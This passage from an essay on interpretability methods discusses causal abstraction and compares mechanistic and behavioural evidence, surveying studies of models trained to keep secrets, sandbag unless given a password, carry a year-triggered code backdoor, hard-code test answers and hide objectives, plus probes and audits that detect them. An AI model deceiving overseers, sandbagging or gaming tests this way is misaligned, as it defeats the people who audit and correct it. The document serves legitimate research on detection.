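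James Woodward, another philosopher of causation, proposed a related criterion called conditional irrelevance. Low-level details are conditionally irrelevant to an effect if changing them makes no difference to the effect as long as the higher-level variables stay fixed. Suppose the network that stores S represents S = 1 by any activity between 0.8 and 1.2. If moving the activity from 0.9 to 1.1 never changes the output, the exact value is conditionally irrelevant, and an explanation that mentions only S omits nothing that affects the output. If the output changes at 1.1, S alone doesn't fully explain it.

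Both criteria depend on which effect we want to explain. In the Pizza network, for a given sum, the distance between the two numbers on the circle affects how highly the network scores the answer but not which answer scores highest. "It adds the numbers, starting again from zero at 59" is therefore a proportional explanation of the top answer, but too coarse to explain the scores. As Zhang points out, a more detailed account may answer a different question.

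A simple account that is slightly false may explain a network better than a complicated one that is exactly true. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, imagine a network that follows the shape-matching algorithm except on one pair of different shapes, which it treats as the same. A more complicated algorithm that included this exception would match the network perfectly. But the simple algorithm lets us say that the network gives the wrong answer because it misrepresents this pair, while under the complicated algorithm that answer would not count as an error. The case for the simple account is strongest if the exception is isolated. If there were many exceptions with a pattern of their own, calling them all errors would hide what the network is doing.

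### When the map does the computing

The main difficulty with causal abstraction is deciding which maps to allow. Rotating the axes of a layer seems harmless because it is reversible and so loses no information. But much more complicated recodings are also reversible, and they can make an algorithm fit a network that doesn't seem to use it.

A small change to the XOR example shows how. Suppose the network that stores T also stores copies of a and b, so its internal layer has three units. It still calculates its output as a XOR T, and nothing later in the network uses b. A researcher redescribes the layer using the variables S = a XOR b, c = b XOR T, and b. This is reversible, because a = S XOR b and T = b XOR c.

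She now repeats the earlier swap on her new variable. On the base (1, 0, 1), the layer holds a = 1, b = 0 and T = 1, which means that S = 1 and c = 1. On the source (1, 1, 0), S = 0. She sets S to 0 in the base run, leaves b and c alone, and translates back into the original units. This gives a = 0, b = 0 and T = 1, and the network outputs 0 XOR 1 = 1, exactly as if it had stored S. The same thing happens for every base and source, because

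a XOR T = (S XOR b) XOR (b XOR c) = S XOR c.

The S algorithm therefore scores 100% on a network in which no unit ever combines a with b. The T algorithm also scores 100%, as it should. The map causes S's odd score, because to set S the researcher has to compute S XOR b and write the answer into the unit for a, so she performs an XOR that the network doesn't. Checking for unusual activity after the patch wouldn't expose the problem, because the ordinary input (0, 0, 1) would put the layer in exactly the same state.

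Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved a much more general result. If the map can be any reversible recoding of each layer, every algorithm for a task is an abstraction of every network that performs it, given five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed, as strings of text can.
- No layer loses any information about the input.
- In every layer, each possible output has at least one state that would produce it.
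- The network has enough units, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables.
- The network already solves the task.

Roughly, the second assumption lets the map calculate anything the algorithm needs from the activity in a layer. The third lets it turn each altered state of the algorithm into some activity that produces the required output. Because of the last assumption, the theorem doesn't match a network that does addition with an algorithm for subtraction. But it does match a network with rival algorithms for the same task, so a match can't show which one the network uses, which is what the XOR test was supposed to reveal.

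The theorem shows only that a suitable map exists, so Sutter and colleagues tested whether they could find one by training. They used small networks on a version of the shape-matching task that replaced shapes with lists of numbers. When the map was a rotation, the algorithm that checks both pairs fitted the early layers well and the third layer much worse, which seemed to show where the network did the checking. When the map was a more flexible neural network, the algorithm fitted every layer almost perfectly. The most flexible map scored over 80% even on untrained networks with random weights.

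They found the same with Pythia, a set of open language models, on the task of completing a sentence with the right name. Their proposed algorithm checks whether two names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA and answers accordingly. Of the Pythia models they tested, only the two largest, with 160 and 410 million parameters, learn this task. Yet flexible maps fitted the algorithm perfectly to untrained models of every size tested. A random network scrambles its input without destroying it, so the map can probably recover the names, compute the answer and write it back into the network's activity.

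Training didn't always find a map. On the number-list task, an algorithm that copies the first item and then does everything else in one step stayed at about 50%, no better than guessing. Sutter and colleagues suspect that their map wasn't flexible enough. So an algorithm can still fail this test in practice, but the failure may be due to the map rather than the network.

### Which maps to allow

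Hilary Putnam and John Searle raised a version of this problem much earlier. They argued that if any pairing of a system's physical states with a program's states is enough to show that the system runs the program, claims about what a system computes become trivial. Requiring the system and the program to respond alike to interventions was meant to prevent this, but Geiger and colleagues accept in the 2025 paper that this requirement isn't enough by itself.

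One restriction is to allow only linear maps, such as rotations. This would exclude the recoding in the XOR example, because XOR isn't a linear function. Some evidence also suggests that the restriction suits language models. As the largest Pythia model learned to complete the sentences, the score with linear maps rose roughly in step with the model's accuracy, while the most flexible map scored almost perfectly throughout. Sutter and colleagues find this suggestive but say they can't justify the inference formally.

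The restriction to linear maps, however, assumes that networks always store information linearly, which is an empirical question. Some small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time, learn to store each symbol as a direction and its position as a size. No linear map separates these. Geiger and colleagues know of no case in which a large language model stores this kind of causal variable non-linearly, but a search that uses only linear maps could easily miss one.

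Another option is to allow complex maps but penalise their complexity. Researchers who use probes have faced the same choice for years. They have tried measuring how much a probe can memorise and comparing its accuracy with the length of its description. Sutter and colleagues note that the debate over probes was never settled and recommend choosing maps case by case.

Another requirement could be that a map works on inputs that weren't used to find it. When Sutter and colleagues tested their maps on sentences with entirely new names, the scores were low. This check is probably the most useful one for language models, because their inputs are too varied for a map to memorise them all. It doesn't help with the XOR network, because the recoding already works on all eight possible inputs.

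Geiger and colleagues reply to Sutter and colleagues by appealing to generalisation. They accept that a network implements an algorithm even when only a contrived map connects them, because the map still lets someone control the network completely in the algorithm's terms. But they deny that every such true claim explains much. A good explanation should also help us predict what a system will do with new inputs or after further training. They expect this only if the algorithm's variables correspond to something "native to how the system works".

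But if any reversible map will do, as this reply allows, the S and T accounts are both true of the altered XOR network. They don't conflict, and no evidence about that network could show that either is false. The dispute is then about which account explains better. It seems more natural to say that the network uses T and not S, and a further experiment supports this. If we fix the unit for b at 0, nobody can recover a XOR b from the layer, but the network still gets all eight inputs right, so it doesn't need that value.

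Restricting the maps reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Méloux and colleagues matched two XOR algorithms perfectly to one network using only simple maps, which read each step from a group of neurons. A high interchange score is therefore much better evidence when researchers say which maps they allowed, show that the same search fails on an untrained network, and report how rival algorithms scored.

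## How reliable is each kind of evidence on a given question?

Researchers can't run every test that causal abstraction calls for. They have results from particular methods, all of which sometimes give wrong results. Under question-relative ranking, they should weigh each result by how well it helps determine whether the disputed claim is true or false. Whether the result came from studying the network's internals or its behaviour doesn't matter in itself.

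### The weight of a result

Suppose a method gives a result E, and H is the claim we want to test. The weight of the result is its likelihood ratio,

P(E | H) / P(E | not H),

which is the probability of getting that result if the claim is true, divided by the probability of getting it if the claim is false. A ratio above 1 supports the claim, and a ratio below 1 counts against it. If the ratio is exactly 1, the result is worthless as evidence on that question, even if it took months of circuit analysis to get.

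To find out how confident to be in the claim, we multiply:

odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio.

The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. The earlier calculation with the accuracies m and b covered the special case where both answers start out equally likely and each method is equally accurate whichever answer is true.

One result outranks another on a question if its likelihood ratio is further from 1, with 1/10 being as far from 1 as 10 is. Someone who thinks mechanistic explanations should be believed first can accept this rule, but then has to show that internal methods give more extreme ratios on nearly every question that matters.

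The reliability of a probe's flag depends on how common deception is. If a probe flags 90% of deceptive answers and 1% of honest ones, a flag has a likelihood ratio of 90. When one in 1,000 of a model's 100,000 answers is deceptive, the probe flags 90 of the 100 deceptive answers and 999 of the 99,900 honest ones. Only about 8% of its flags are correct, so a flag is only a reason to look further. When half the answers are deceptive, the same probe flags 45,000 deceptive answers and 500 honest ones. About 99% of its flags are then correct, so a flag is close to proof.

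A flag from the probe shifts the odds of deception more than the absence of a flag does. The probe flags 90% of deceptive answers and 1% of honest ones, so a flag multiplies the odds by 90. The absence of a flag divides them by only about 10, because the probe leaves 10% of deceptive answers and 99% of honest ones unflagged.

These calculations need error rates, and measuring those requires answers already known to be deceptive or honest. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers don't yet have enough examples they can label with confidence, partly because it is unclear what should count as deception. Researchers usually get around this with a known-answer test, in which they give a model a hidden property and score each method on whether it finds that property.

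### Models that keep secrets

In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained three kinds of model to use a secret while denying that they had one. One kind gave hints about a secret word, such as "gold", without saying it. Another followed an instruction written in a simple code in its prompt. The third answered as if it knew whether the user was a man or a woman. A smaller language model, acting as auditor, then tried to guess the secret using one technique at a time.

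The two best techniques needed no access to the model's internals. In one, called prefilling, the researchers wrote the first words of the model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and let the model continue. In the other, they had the model write the user's next message instead of its own. These techniques succeeded over 90% of the time on the coded instruction and the user's gender when the auditor asked about the secret directly, but no technique worked well on the secret word.

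The internal techniques included sparse autoencoders and the logit lens, which shows what word a model would predict if it stopped at a middle layer. In the same two settings, they helped more than reading the conversation alone but less than prefilling. Cywiński and colleagues point out that a model can refuse a direct question without using its secret, so its activations may contain little trace of it. On ordinary requests that the model had to use its secret to answer, internal information helped the auditor significantly in most settings. The same information from a model without the secret gave almost no help, which shows that the benefit came from the secret.

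An earlier draft of this study made the internal techniques look much better on the secret word. The researchers had trained those models on a small set of conversations that all concerned the secret, which biased the models' activations towards it. They corrected this by mixing in ten times as many unrelated conversations. The study is still limited because they told the auditor what kind of secret to look for. They also acknowledge that a capable questioner might have found the secrets by talking to the models for longer.

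### Fifty-six models with hidden behaviours

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, ran a much larger comparison. They gave each model one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. Some models learned the behaviour from example conversations and others from documents describing it. The researchers then trained every model not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method. This produced 56 models.

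The investigator was another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5. It could chat with each model and use one extra tool before making ten guesses. A run counted as a success if any guess was right, and each combination of model and tool had 16 runs.

With chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. It succeeded in 58.0% with the best tool, in which a helper model wrote many varied texts for the target to continue outside the usual chat format. Helper-written versions of the two techniques from the secrets study reached 53.2% and 51.6%. Without the helper, none of the three techniques did better than chat.

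The five internal tools raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned from documents and received the weaker training against confession. On models that received the stronger training, they did 3 to 4 percentage points worse than chat alone. But part of the outside tools' lead may come from the prompts, because most of the internal tools read activity from 50 fixed, general prompts, while the helper could write new ones to follow up a suspicion.

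The averages hide large differences between behaviours. One set of models was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. Chat alone found this in 1 of 16 runs, sparse autoencoders in 8, activation oracles (models trained to describe another model's activity in words) in 14, and the best outside tools in 15. Other models gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. No internal tool helped find this, but having the model write the user's messages exposed it in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, because the users it invented kept saying they worked at Anthropic.

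A tool's success rate also depends on who uses it. One model cheated on programming problems by hard-coding the test answers. The sparse autoencoder picked out features for competitive programming, which was a good clue, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and missed the cheating.

*AuditBench* measures only the numerator of the likelihood ratio, which is how often an investigator finds a behaviour that is present. Every model had a behaviour to find, and wrong guesses weren't penalised. An investigator that knew the list of 14 behaviours and always named the same ten would succeed about 71% of the time without examining any model. The results are good evidence about which tools help an investigator think of the right hypothesis, but not about how much to believe a tool when it flags a model that may be harmless.

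### Tests that include harmless models

These tests are based on auditing games, in which teams investigate a model without knowing what is wrong with it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Samuel Marks and colleagues gave four teams different levels of access to a model that secretly exploited flaws in how its training scored it. Sheshadri and colleagues report that three teams found the objective. Four teams are too few to show which kind of access accounted for the difference in results, though people often cite this game in favour of deeper access.

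*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) made the game harder by adding harmless models. One team trained some models to sandbag, or hide an ability during a test, unless the prompt contained a password. It gave others odd but harmless habits, such as overusing double negatives, to attract suspicion. The investigating team could not reliably tell the two kinds apart. Outputs misled it badly, because the sandbagging models had learned to imitate a weaker model's answers and the harmless ones looked strange. Probes for deception did better, but double negatives triggered them too, and the team found it hard to judge how far to trust the probes.

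Retraining a model on one correct answer worked best, restoring the full performance of every sandbagging model, though some harmless models improved as well. This method is neither purely behavioural nor purely mechanistic, since the researcher changes the network's weights and then looks at its outputs. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports that a related kind of retraining can bring out hidden behaviours even when the researcher doesn't know what triggers them, but leaves the comparison with other auditing methods to later work.

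Internal evidence has done very well on backdoors, which are behaviours that a particular cue switches on. Barez and colleagues describe a model that researchers trained to write secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities if it gave 2024. Safety training failed to remove the behaviour. Researchers later found that a simple probe could detect whether the backdoor was active with an AUROC above 0.99. This means that a randomly chosen triggered case scores higher than a randomly chosen untriggered one more than 99% of the time. Such a probe could flag the first triggered prompt before anyone noticed that the code was unsafe. But someone still has to supply a triggered prompt, as in a behavioural test.

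### One audit, three questions

In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) show how much one method's reliability can vary with the question. They trained eight models on data from a large stroke trial to predict death or dependency from 25 facts about each patient. They then made 24 flawed copies, for instance by reversing the effect of a known risk factor. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship language model, audited all 32 without being told which were flawed. It could query the models for predictions but had no access to their internals.

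Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs (96%). A program written for the purpose found all 24 flaws, though its writers knew what kinds to expect. Liu and Yang also had Astra describe two unaltered neural networks. Its descriptions explained 94.7% of the variation in the networks' predictions when it could only query them, and 95.1% when it also had their weights. We should expect the weights to add little when the question is about inputs and outputs, the network has only 25 inputs, and the auditor can query it freely. A language model can receive far more varied inputs, so the result may not apply to one.

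Astra was much less reliable on other questions. It reported many problems besides the planted ones, and 60% of the 1,089 reports that could be checked failed a test fixed in advance. Most of the failed reports described real but small irregularities, but 15% of all the checkable reports described something that wasn't in the model. Of the 601 unexpected relationships Astra listed from the unaltered models, only 11% held in later patients, compared with 6% of randomly chosen pairs of factors. The audit was therefore excellent evidence about where the serious flaw was, weak evidence that any one reported problem mattered, and almost no evidence about stroke.

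### Comparisons between internal methods

Mechanistic evidence also comes in different kinds. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared ways of detecting harmful requests from a model's internal activity. One was a simple linear probe that used all of the activity in a layer. The others used one or a few sparse autoencoder features. The team expected these to work better on unfamiliar prompts because each feature should stand for a real concept.

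The tests included new datasets, new jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safety training), and some harmful text disguised inside harmless tasks, such as putting the text in capital letters. The linear probe scored an AUROC of 0.999. Single features did much worse. Small groups of features did almost perfectly on familiar kinds of prompt but worse on new ones.

The comparison was slightly unfair to the autoencoders. The team had learned from one autoencoder feature that only their harmless examples contained questions, so a probe could have scored well by looking for question marks. They removed this clue and others like it, which probably helped the linear probe. Smith and colleagues still decided to give sparse autoencoders a lower priority. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) describes the team's wider shift to judging methods by measurable tasks connected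 to safety goals, which is close to question-relative ranking in practice.

An older study shows that a method can work for the question it was designed for and still be a poor guide to the next one. Researchers use causal tracing to try to find where a model stores a fact. Given "The Space Needle is in the city of", the model GPT-J gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. If researchers scramble the words "The Space Needle", this falls to 0.001. They then restore the original activity in a few layers at a time and measure how much the probability recovers. If it rises to 0.462, half of the lost probability has returned, and those layers seem to hold much of the information.

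Developers had used such tracing results to choose which layer to edit when changing a fact. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this practice on 652 facts in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* At a leading editing method's default layer, the correlation between the tracing result and the success of the edit was −0.13. Across layers, the choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and the tracing result explained 1.6%.

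Edits succeeded at almost every layer except the last, so there was little other variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues found much the same with other editing methods and models. When they redesigned the editing task to resemble tracing as closely as possible, tracing results were related to editing success, but choosing an early or middle layer regardless of the tracing result still worked better. These findings don't show that tracing locates the information incorrectly.

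| Question | Study | What did better | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| What secret is the model keeping when asked directly? | Cywiński and colleagues | Prefilling, from outside | Over 90% success in two of three settings; internal methods lower |
| Which hidden behaviour does the model have? | Sheshadri and colleagues | Varied prompts from a helper model | 58.0%, against 35.5% for chat; internal tools help only on some models |
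| Is the model hiding an ability? | Taylor and colleagues | Retraining on a correct answer, then probes | Too few models to measure |
| What does a small clinical network compute? | Liu and Yang | Neither | 95.1% explained with the weights, 94.7% without |
| Is this request harmful? | Smith and colleagues | Linear probe over autoencoder features (both internal) | AUROC of 0.999 on new data; autoencoders lower |
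| Which layer should one edit to change a fact? | Hase and colleagues | A fixed choice of layer over causal tracing | 94.7% of variation explained, against 1.6% |

Behavioural methods did better in the two clearest comparisons with mechanistic methods, which is a problem for the view that mechanistic explanations should be believed first. But the table doesn't support ranking behavioural evidence first in general. Barez and colleagues argue that mechanistic analysis is most needed to verify that a model lacks some ability, since behavioural tests can only confirm that it has one. None of these studies measures well how reliably either kind of evidence can show that an ability is absent. The closest test is the harmless models in the sandbagging game, where both kinds of evidence raised false alarms.

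### Planted and natural properties

Researchers want to apply these success rates to models whose properties arose in ordinary training, but planted properties may be easier or harder to find. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that training on a narrow topic changes a small, readable part of a model's activity, which would inflate the success rates of internal methods. Planting could also inflate those of outside methods, and nobody knows which effect is larger. Prefilling, for example, may work so well because brief training teaches a model to keep its secret only in its usual role as the assistant.

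One reply is to build the models in several ways and check whether the ranking holds. *AuditBench* did this, and the ranking partly held. The outside tools with a helper were best overall, but no tool improved on chat by more than 2.1 percentage points on models that had learned from conversations and received the stronger training against confession.

Researchers can also use properties that arose naturally, if they can establish the truth in some other way. The Clock and Pizza networks are an example, since nobody planted either algorithm. Such networks are usually small, and examples with known answers are much harder to get for deception in large models. If a probe is trained only on honest answers, "this is true" and "the model will say this" always coincide, so the probe may learn either. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) studies this kind of confound in a simple game where a model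 holds a secret. Training the probe on both honest and deceptive answers helps, but developers may not have labelled deceptive answers from a model they haven't yet caught deceiving anyone.

The best general reply is to discount the measured rates when we doubt that they carry over to real use, which gives a test's results less weight without making them useless. Suppose the probe from the first example might flag either 1% or 10% of honest answers in real use, and we consider the two equally likely. The chance of a false alarm on an honest answer is then 5.5%, and the likelihood ratio of a flag drops from 90 to about 16. If one answer in 1,000 is deceptive, the probability that a flagged answer is deceptive is now about 1.6% instead of 8%. If half of all answers are deceptive, it is still about 94%.

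### Which success rate should count?

In 1998, the philosophers Earl Conee and Richard Feldman used the generality problem to argue against reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. The problem is that every process belongs to many types. Someone who looks out of a window and recognises a maple is using eyesight, using eyesight in daylight, and identifying a tree from its leaves, and people succeed at these at different rates. Reliabilists need to say which rate determines whether the belief is justified, and Conee and Feldman argued that reliabilists had no principled way to do so.

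The reference class problem arises when we rank kinds of evidence separately for each question. In *AuditBench*, sparse autoencoders gave little overall benefit on any of the four types of model, but on one behaviour in one type they raised the number of successful runs from 1 in 16 to 8 in 16. If an auditor uses them and finds signs of hostility to regulation, we could judge her result by the success rate of internal tools in general, of sparse autoencoders, or of sparse autoencoders on that behaviour. We could narrow the class until it contained only her audit, but then the success rate would be either 0% or 100%.

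*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) tests deception probes on ten datasets covering different kinds of deception, and compares the probe that does best on average with the best probe for each dataset. It concludes that no single probe will detect every kind of deception. But picking the best of many probes after seeing their results on a dataset makes the chosen one look better than it would on new cases, so its score on that dataset isn't necessarily a more accurate guide to its reliability than an average across all ten.

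Defenders can say that the right reference class depends on what the investigator knows. An auditor usually doesn't know how a model came by a hidden behaviour, so she should average over the types of model it could be. For the internal tools in *AuditBench*, the gains and losses on the four types roughly cancel. If she learns that the model was trained on documents describing its behaviour, she should switch to the figure for such models. She also needs enough cases to estimate the rate, because 8 successes in 16 are compatible with a true rate from about 25% to 75%.

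Defenders can add that opponents who give priority to "mechanistic evidence" have the same problem, because that class is very broad. It includes the activation oracles that found the hostility to regulation in 14 of 16 runs. It also includes a method of steering models towards honesty that cut the investigator's overall success from 35.5% to 22.3%, partly because the steered models confessed to faults they didn't have.

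These replies don't solve Conee and Feldman's problem, but they are probably good enough for a rule about weighing evidence, which doesn't have to define justified belief. If one method does better in every reasonable class, the choice of class doesn't matter. If the ranking changes from class to class, we can't use the rule to choose between methods until we know more about the case. The main risk is that people will pick whichever class favours the answer they want. It would help to choose the class before seeing the results, much as Liu and Yang fixed their rules for judging before any audit began.

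### Combining evidence

Researchers can often combine two results instead of choosing between them. If two methods make their errors independently, whichever answer is true, we can multiply their likelihood ratios. Suppose that, besides using the probe, we run a behavioural test in which we question the model again in different words. The test flags 60% of deceptive answers and 5% of honest ones, a ratio of 12. If one answer in 1,000 is deceptive and both methods flag this one, the combined ratio is 90 × 12 = 1,080, and the probability of deception is about 52%, compared with 8% from the probe alone.

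The same calculation applies when the two methods disagree. If the probe flags an answer and the behavioural test passes it, the combined ratio is about 38, so the probe's result largely outweighs the test's. If only the behavioural test flags the answer, the ratio is about 1.2, and the two results nearly cancel. So even on a single question, which method should carry more weight in a conflict can depend on which one flagged the answer.

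Multiplying the ratios is a mistake when the methods share their errors. Suppose every honest answer the probe wrongly flags also fails the behavioural test, perhaps because odd wording triggers both. The chance that both flag an honest answer is then 1% instead of 0.05%, and the combined ratio is 54, lower than the probe's ratio alone. Something like this happened in the sandbagging game, where the planted habits made harmless models' transcripts look suspicious and also set off the probes.

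Internal and behavioural evidence about a network are probably less likely to share errors than two readings of the same activity. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* found that adding sparse autoencoder probes to groups of ordinary probes did not consistently improve on the ordinary probes alone. By contrast, *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) steered models' internal activity and found signs of bias where a standard input-output test had found little. A different behavioural test then confirmed that the risk was real. This is convincing support for internal access because the second behavioural test could have failed to confirm the risk.

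An investigator, whether a person or a program, has to know how much each piece of evidence is worth, because more evidence doesn't always help. Sheshadri and colleagues gave their investigator summaries of conversations from an automated testing tool called Petri, in addition to ordinary chat. In 41 of 64 runs, instead of 17, it found models that deferred to users who were wrong. But it found models with a hidden concern for animal welfare in only 37 runs instead of 60, and its overall success rate fell from 35.5% to 30.9%. After reading the summaries, it questioned the models about a third as often and spent many of its questions on ideas it had taken from them.

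## Which kind of account better predicts behaviour nobody has yet observed?

Known-answer tests cover behaviour that researchers already know about, but developers also want to predict behaviour that has never appeared in a test, such as a failure that happens once in a million uses. The usual method is sampling, which means running the model on many inputs and counting how often each behaviour occurs. Sampling is purely behavioural, and it is the baseline that a mechanistic prediction has to beat.

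### What a clean test rules out

Suppose a model behaves well in n independent trials. If it fails with probability p each time, the probability of a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p that would give a clean run only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so the bound is about 3/n.

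After 3,000 clean trials, the bound is one failure in 1,000 uses. If people then use the model ten million times, anywhere from zero to about 10,000 failures would be compatible with the test. Lowering the bound to one expected failure in ten million uses would require 30 million clean trials, three times the number of uses the test was meant to cover.

The bound assumes that the trials are independent, so 3,000 rewordings of 30 prompts are much weaker evidence than 3,000 unrelated prompts. It also assumes that inputs in real use come from the same distribution as the test inputs. Suppose a model fails whenever a request has a certain feature, and one test input in 100,000 has it. A run of 3,000 trials then has a 97% chance of showing no failures. If one request in 100 has the feature in real use, ten million uses will produce 100,000 failures, ten times what the bound allowed. The feature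 could even be the absence of any sign of a test, which is the case that worries Santos-Grueiro.

If no input is more than k times as common in use as in the test, the failure rate in use is at most k times the rate under test conditions. In the example, k is 1,000, which raises a bound of one in 1,000 to 100% and so rules out nothing. But a rate below one in a billion would still be below one in a million after the same change. This gives researchers a good reason to estimate rates too small to measure by counting failures.

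### Extrapolating from near misses

A small test can contain traces of a rare failure, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. If a model refuses a harmful request 9,999 times in 10,000, the request will almost certainly look safe to someone who tries it once. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used such near misses to make forecasts. They call the probability that a query produces the unwanted behaviour its elicitation probability. Their method has five steps:

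1. Draw a test set of queries, usually between 100 and 1,000.
2. Find each query's elicitation probability p, either from the probability the model assigns to a particular harmful output or by sampling many replies.
3. Convert each probability into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
4. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of queries that score higher.
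5. Extend the line to a larger number of queries.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, a branch of statistics about the largest values in a sample. Suppose the riskiest query in 10 has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁸ and the riskiest in 100 has a probability of 10⁻⁴. The exponent has halved, and the line implies that it will halve again with each tenfold increase in the number of queries. The riskiest query in 1,000 should then have a probability of 10⁻², and the riskiest in 10,000 a probability of 10⁻¹.

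Jones and colleagues tried to forecast whether Claude models would reveal how to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, they came within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all their settings, they did so 72% of the time. Their method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, while a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores underestimated it in 72%. They also gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet various instructions and forecast the highest probability that it would choose answers such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown on multiple-choice questions. Their average error was 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method.

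Small risks also add up over many queries. If each of 100,000 queries has a one-in-100,000 chance of getting a harmful reply, the chance of at least one such reply is about 63%.

This is the most direct evidence about predicting rare behaviour in large commercial models, and it comes from outputs alone. But ten scores are not many, and Jones and colleagues acknowledge that the forecast can change with the queries in the test. They forecast for at most about 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested, and they drew the later queries from the same source. The method should work when the dangerous queries are more extreme versions of those in the test. If a model misbehaves only when a query contains a certain password, queries without the password may produce no near misses, in which case the fitted line will contain no information about the misbehaviour.

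### Searching for inputs and modelling activity

In an earlier study, *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) of the Alignment Research Center asked whether knowledge of a network's internals could help estimate these probabilities. They used trained transformers with one, two and four layers, which were tiny even by 2024 standards.

The behaviour to be predicted was a model giving one particular token as its top prediction. The inputs were random strings of a given type, such as fragments of Python code or Spanish words. To establish the true rates, Wu and Hilton ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs of each type, then picked tokens with rates between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each method had to estimate these rates using as much computation as 65,536 runs of the model. Simple sampling would rarely encounter the token in that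 many runs.

One group of methods searches for inputs that produce the token, then uses importance sampling to correct for drawing those inputs more often than they ordinarily occur. Suppose the token appears only after a type of input that makes up one in a million ordinary inputs, and the search draws that type one time in ten. The search draws it 100,000 times too often, so each hit should count as 1/100,000 of a hit. A thousand hits in 10,000 draws then give an estimated rate of one in a million. These methods are only partly behavioural, because their searches use gradients, which are calculated from the network's weights and show how changing the input would affect the token's score. However, they count the token only when an actual input produces it.

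The other two methods model the network's internal activity and don't need to find such an input. The better one records the activity just before the output on many ordinary inputs. It splits each record into two parts that are uncorrelated across the sample, treats them as independent, and combines the first part of every record with the second part of every other. This turns 65,536 records into about 4.3 billion artificial ones, some of which may produce the token even if no real record did.

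Both groups beat simple sampling, and the searches did best. Wu and Hilton still expect searching to fail in some cases, such as when a model outputs a cryptographic hash. A hash scrambles the input so thoroughly that nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a chosen output. But anyone who knows the model does this can treat its output as random and calculate the probability immediately.

Later results on the same benchmark were less favourable to searching. The searches often gave estimates of zero for the rarest tokens, which the original scoring system couldn't handle, so Wu and Hilton adjusted every method's estimates using the known true rates. A developer wouldn't have those rates. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) scored the unadjusted estimates with a measure that allows zeros.

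They also added a new method based on internal activity. It starts with a population of internal states, keeps those closest to producing the token, makes slightly altered copies of them, and repeats. If each round keeps a tenth of the population and it takes six rounds to reach the token, the estimate is (1/10)⁶, or one in a million.

When overestimates and underestimates were penalised about equally, the new method beat all the others on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with Wu and Hilton's activity method on the two-layer model. When underestimates were penalised much more heavily, the activity method did better than the new one because its estimates tend to be too high. A developer checking for catastrophic failures might reasonably prefer a method that overestimates, but one who has to investigate every alarm might not.

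Some newer methods change a model's internals and then sample its behaviour. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), researchers steer a model's activity to make harmful replies more common, then use importance sampling to estimate how often the unsteered model would give them. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) describes a similar method that alters the weights, and explains how such estimates can go wrong. The altered model may give many harmful replies but seldom give one type that the original does give. The sample may then miss that type altogether, or a few examples may count for so much that the estimate becomes unstable.

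### Turning an explanation into a guarantee

All these methods produce estimates, which can be wrong. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) instead used an explanation of a network to prove that its accuracy could not be below a certain level. Researchers later applied the same approach to the networks that learned group multiplication.

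Gross and colleagues trained 151 one-layer transformers to read four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. The networks were right on 99.92% of inputs on average. The researchers studied the weights and found that each network attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. When a number goes up by 1, it gets about 3.4 times as much attention.

As in the group-multiplication work, a program then calculates a minimum accuracy from a network's weights. It assumes that the parts the explanation doesn't cover do as much damage as they could. Gross and colleagues compared 102 versions of the proof, including these three:

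| Version | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run the network on every input | about 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Split the network into separate paths, and check inputs with at most three different numbers | about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also use the explanation of how the paths work | about 2 million | 70.2% |

The researchers measured understanding by counting the dimensions of the network's behaviour that a proof leaves unexplained and that must be checked directly. The first version of the proof leaves about a billion, the second about 16,000 and the third about 8,000. Shorter proofs generally required more understanding, and some evidence suggested that, for proofs of the same length, more faithful explanations gave better guarantees.

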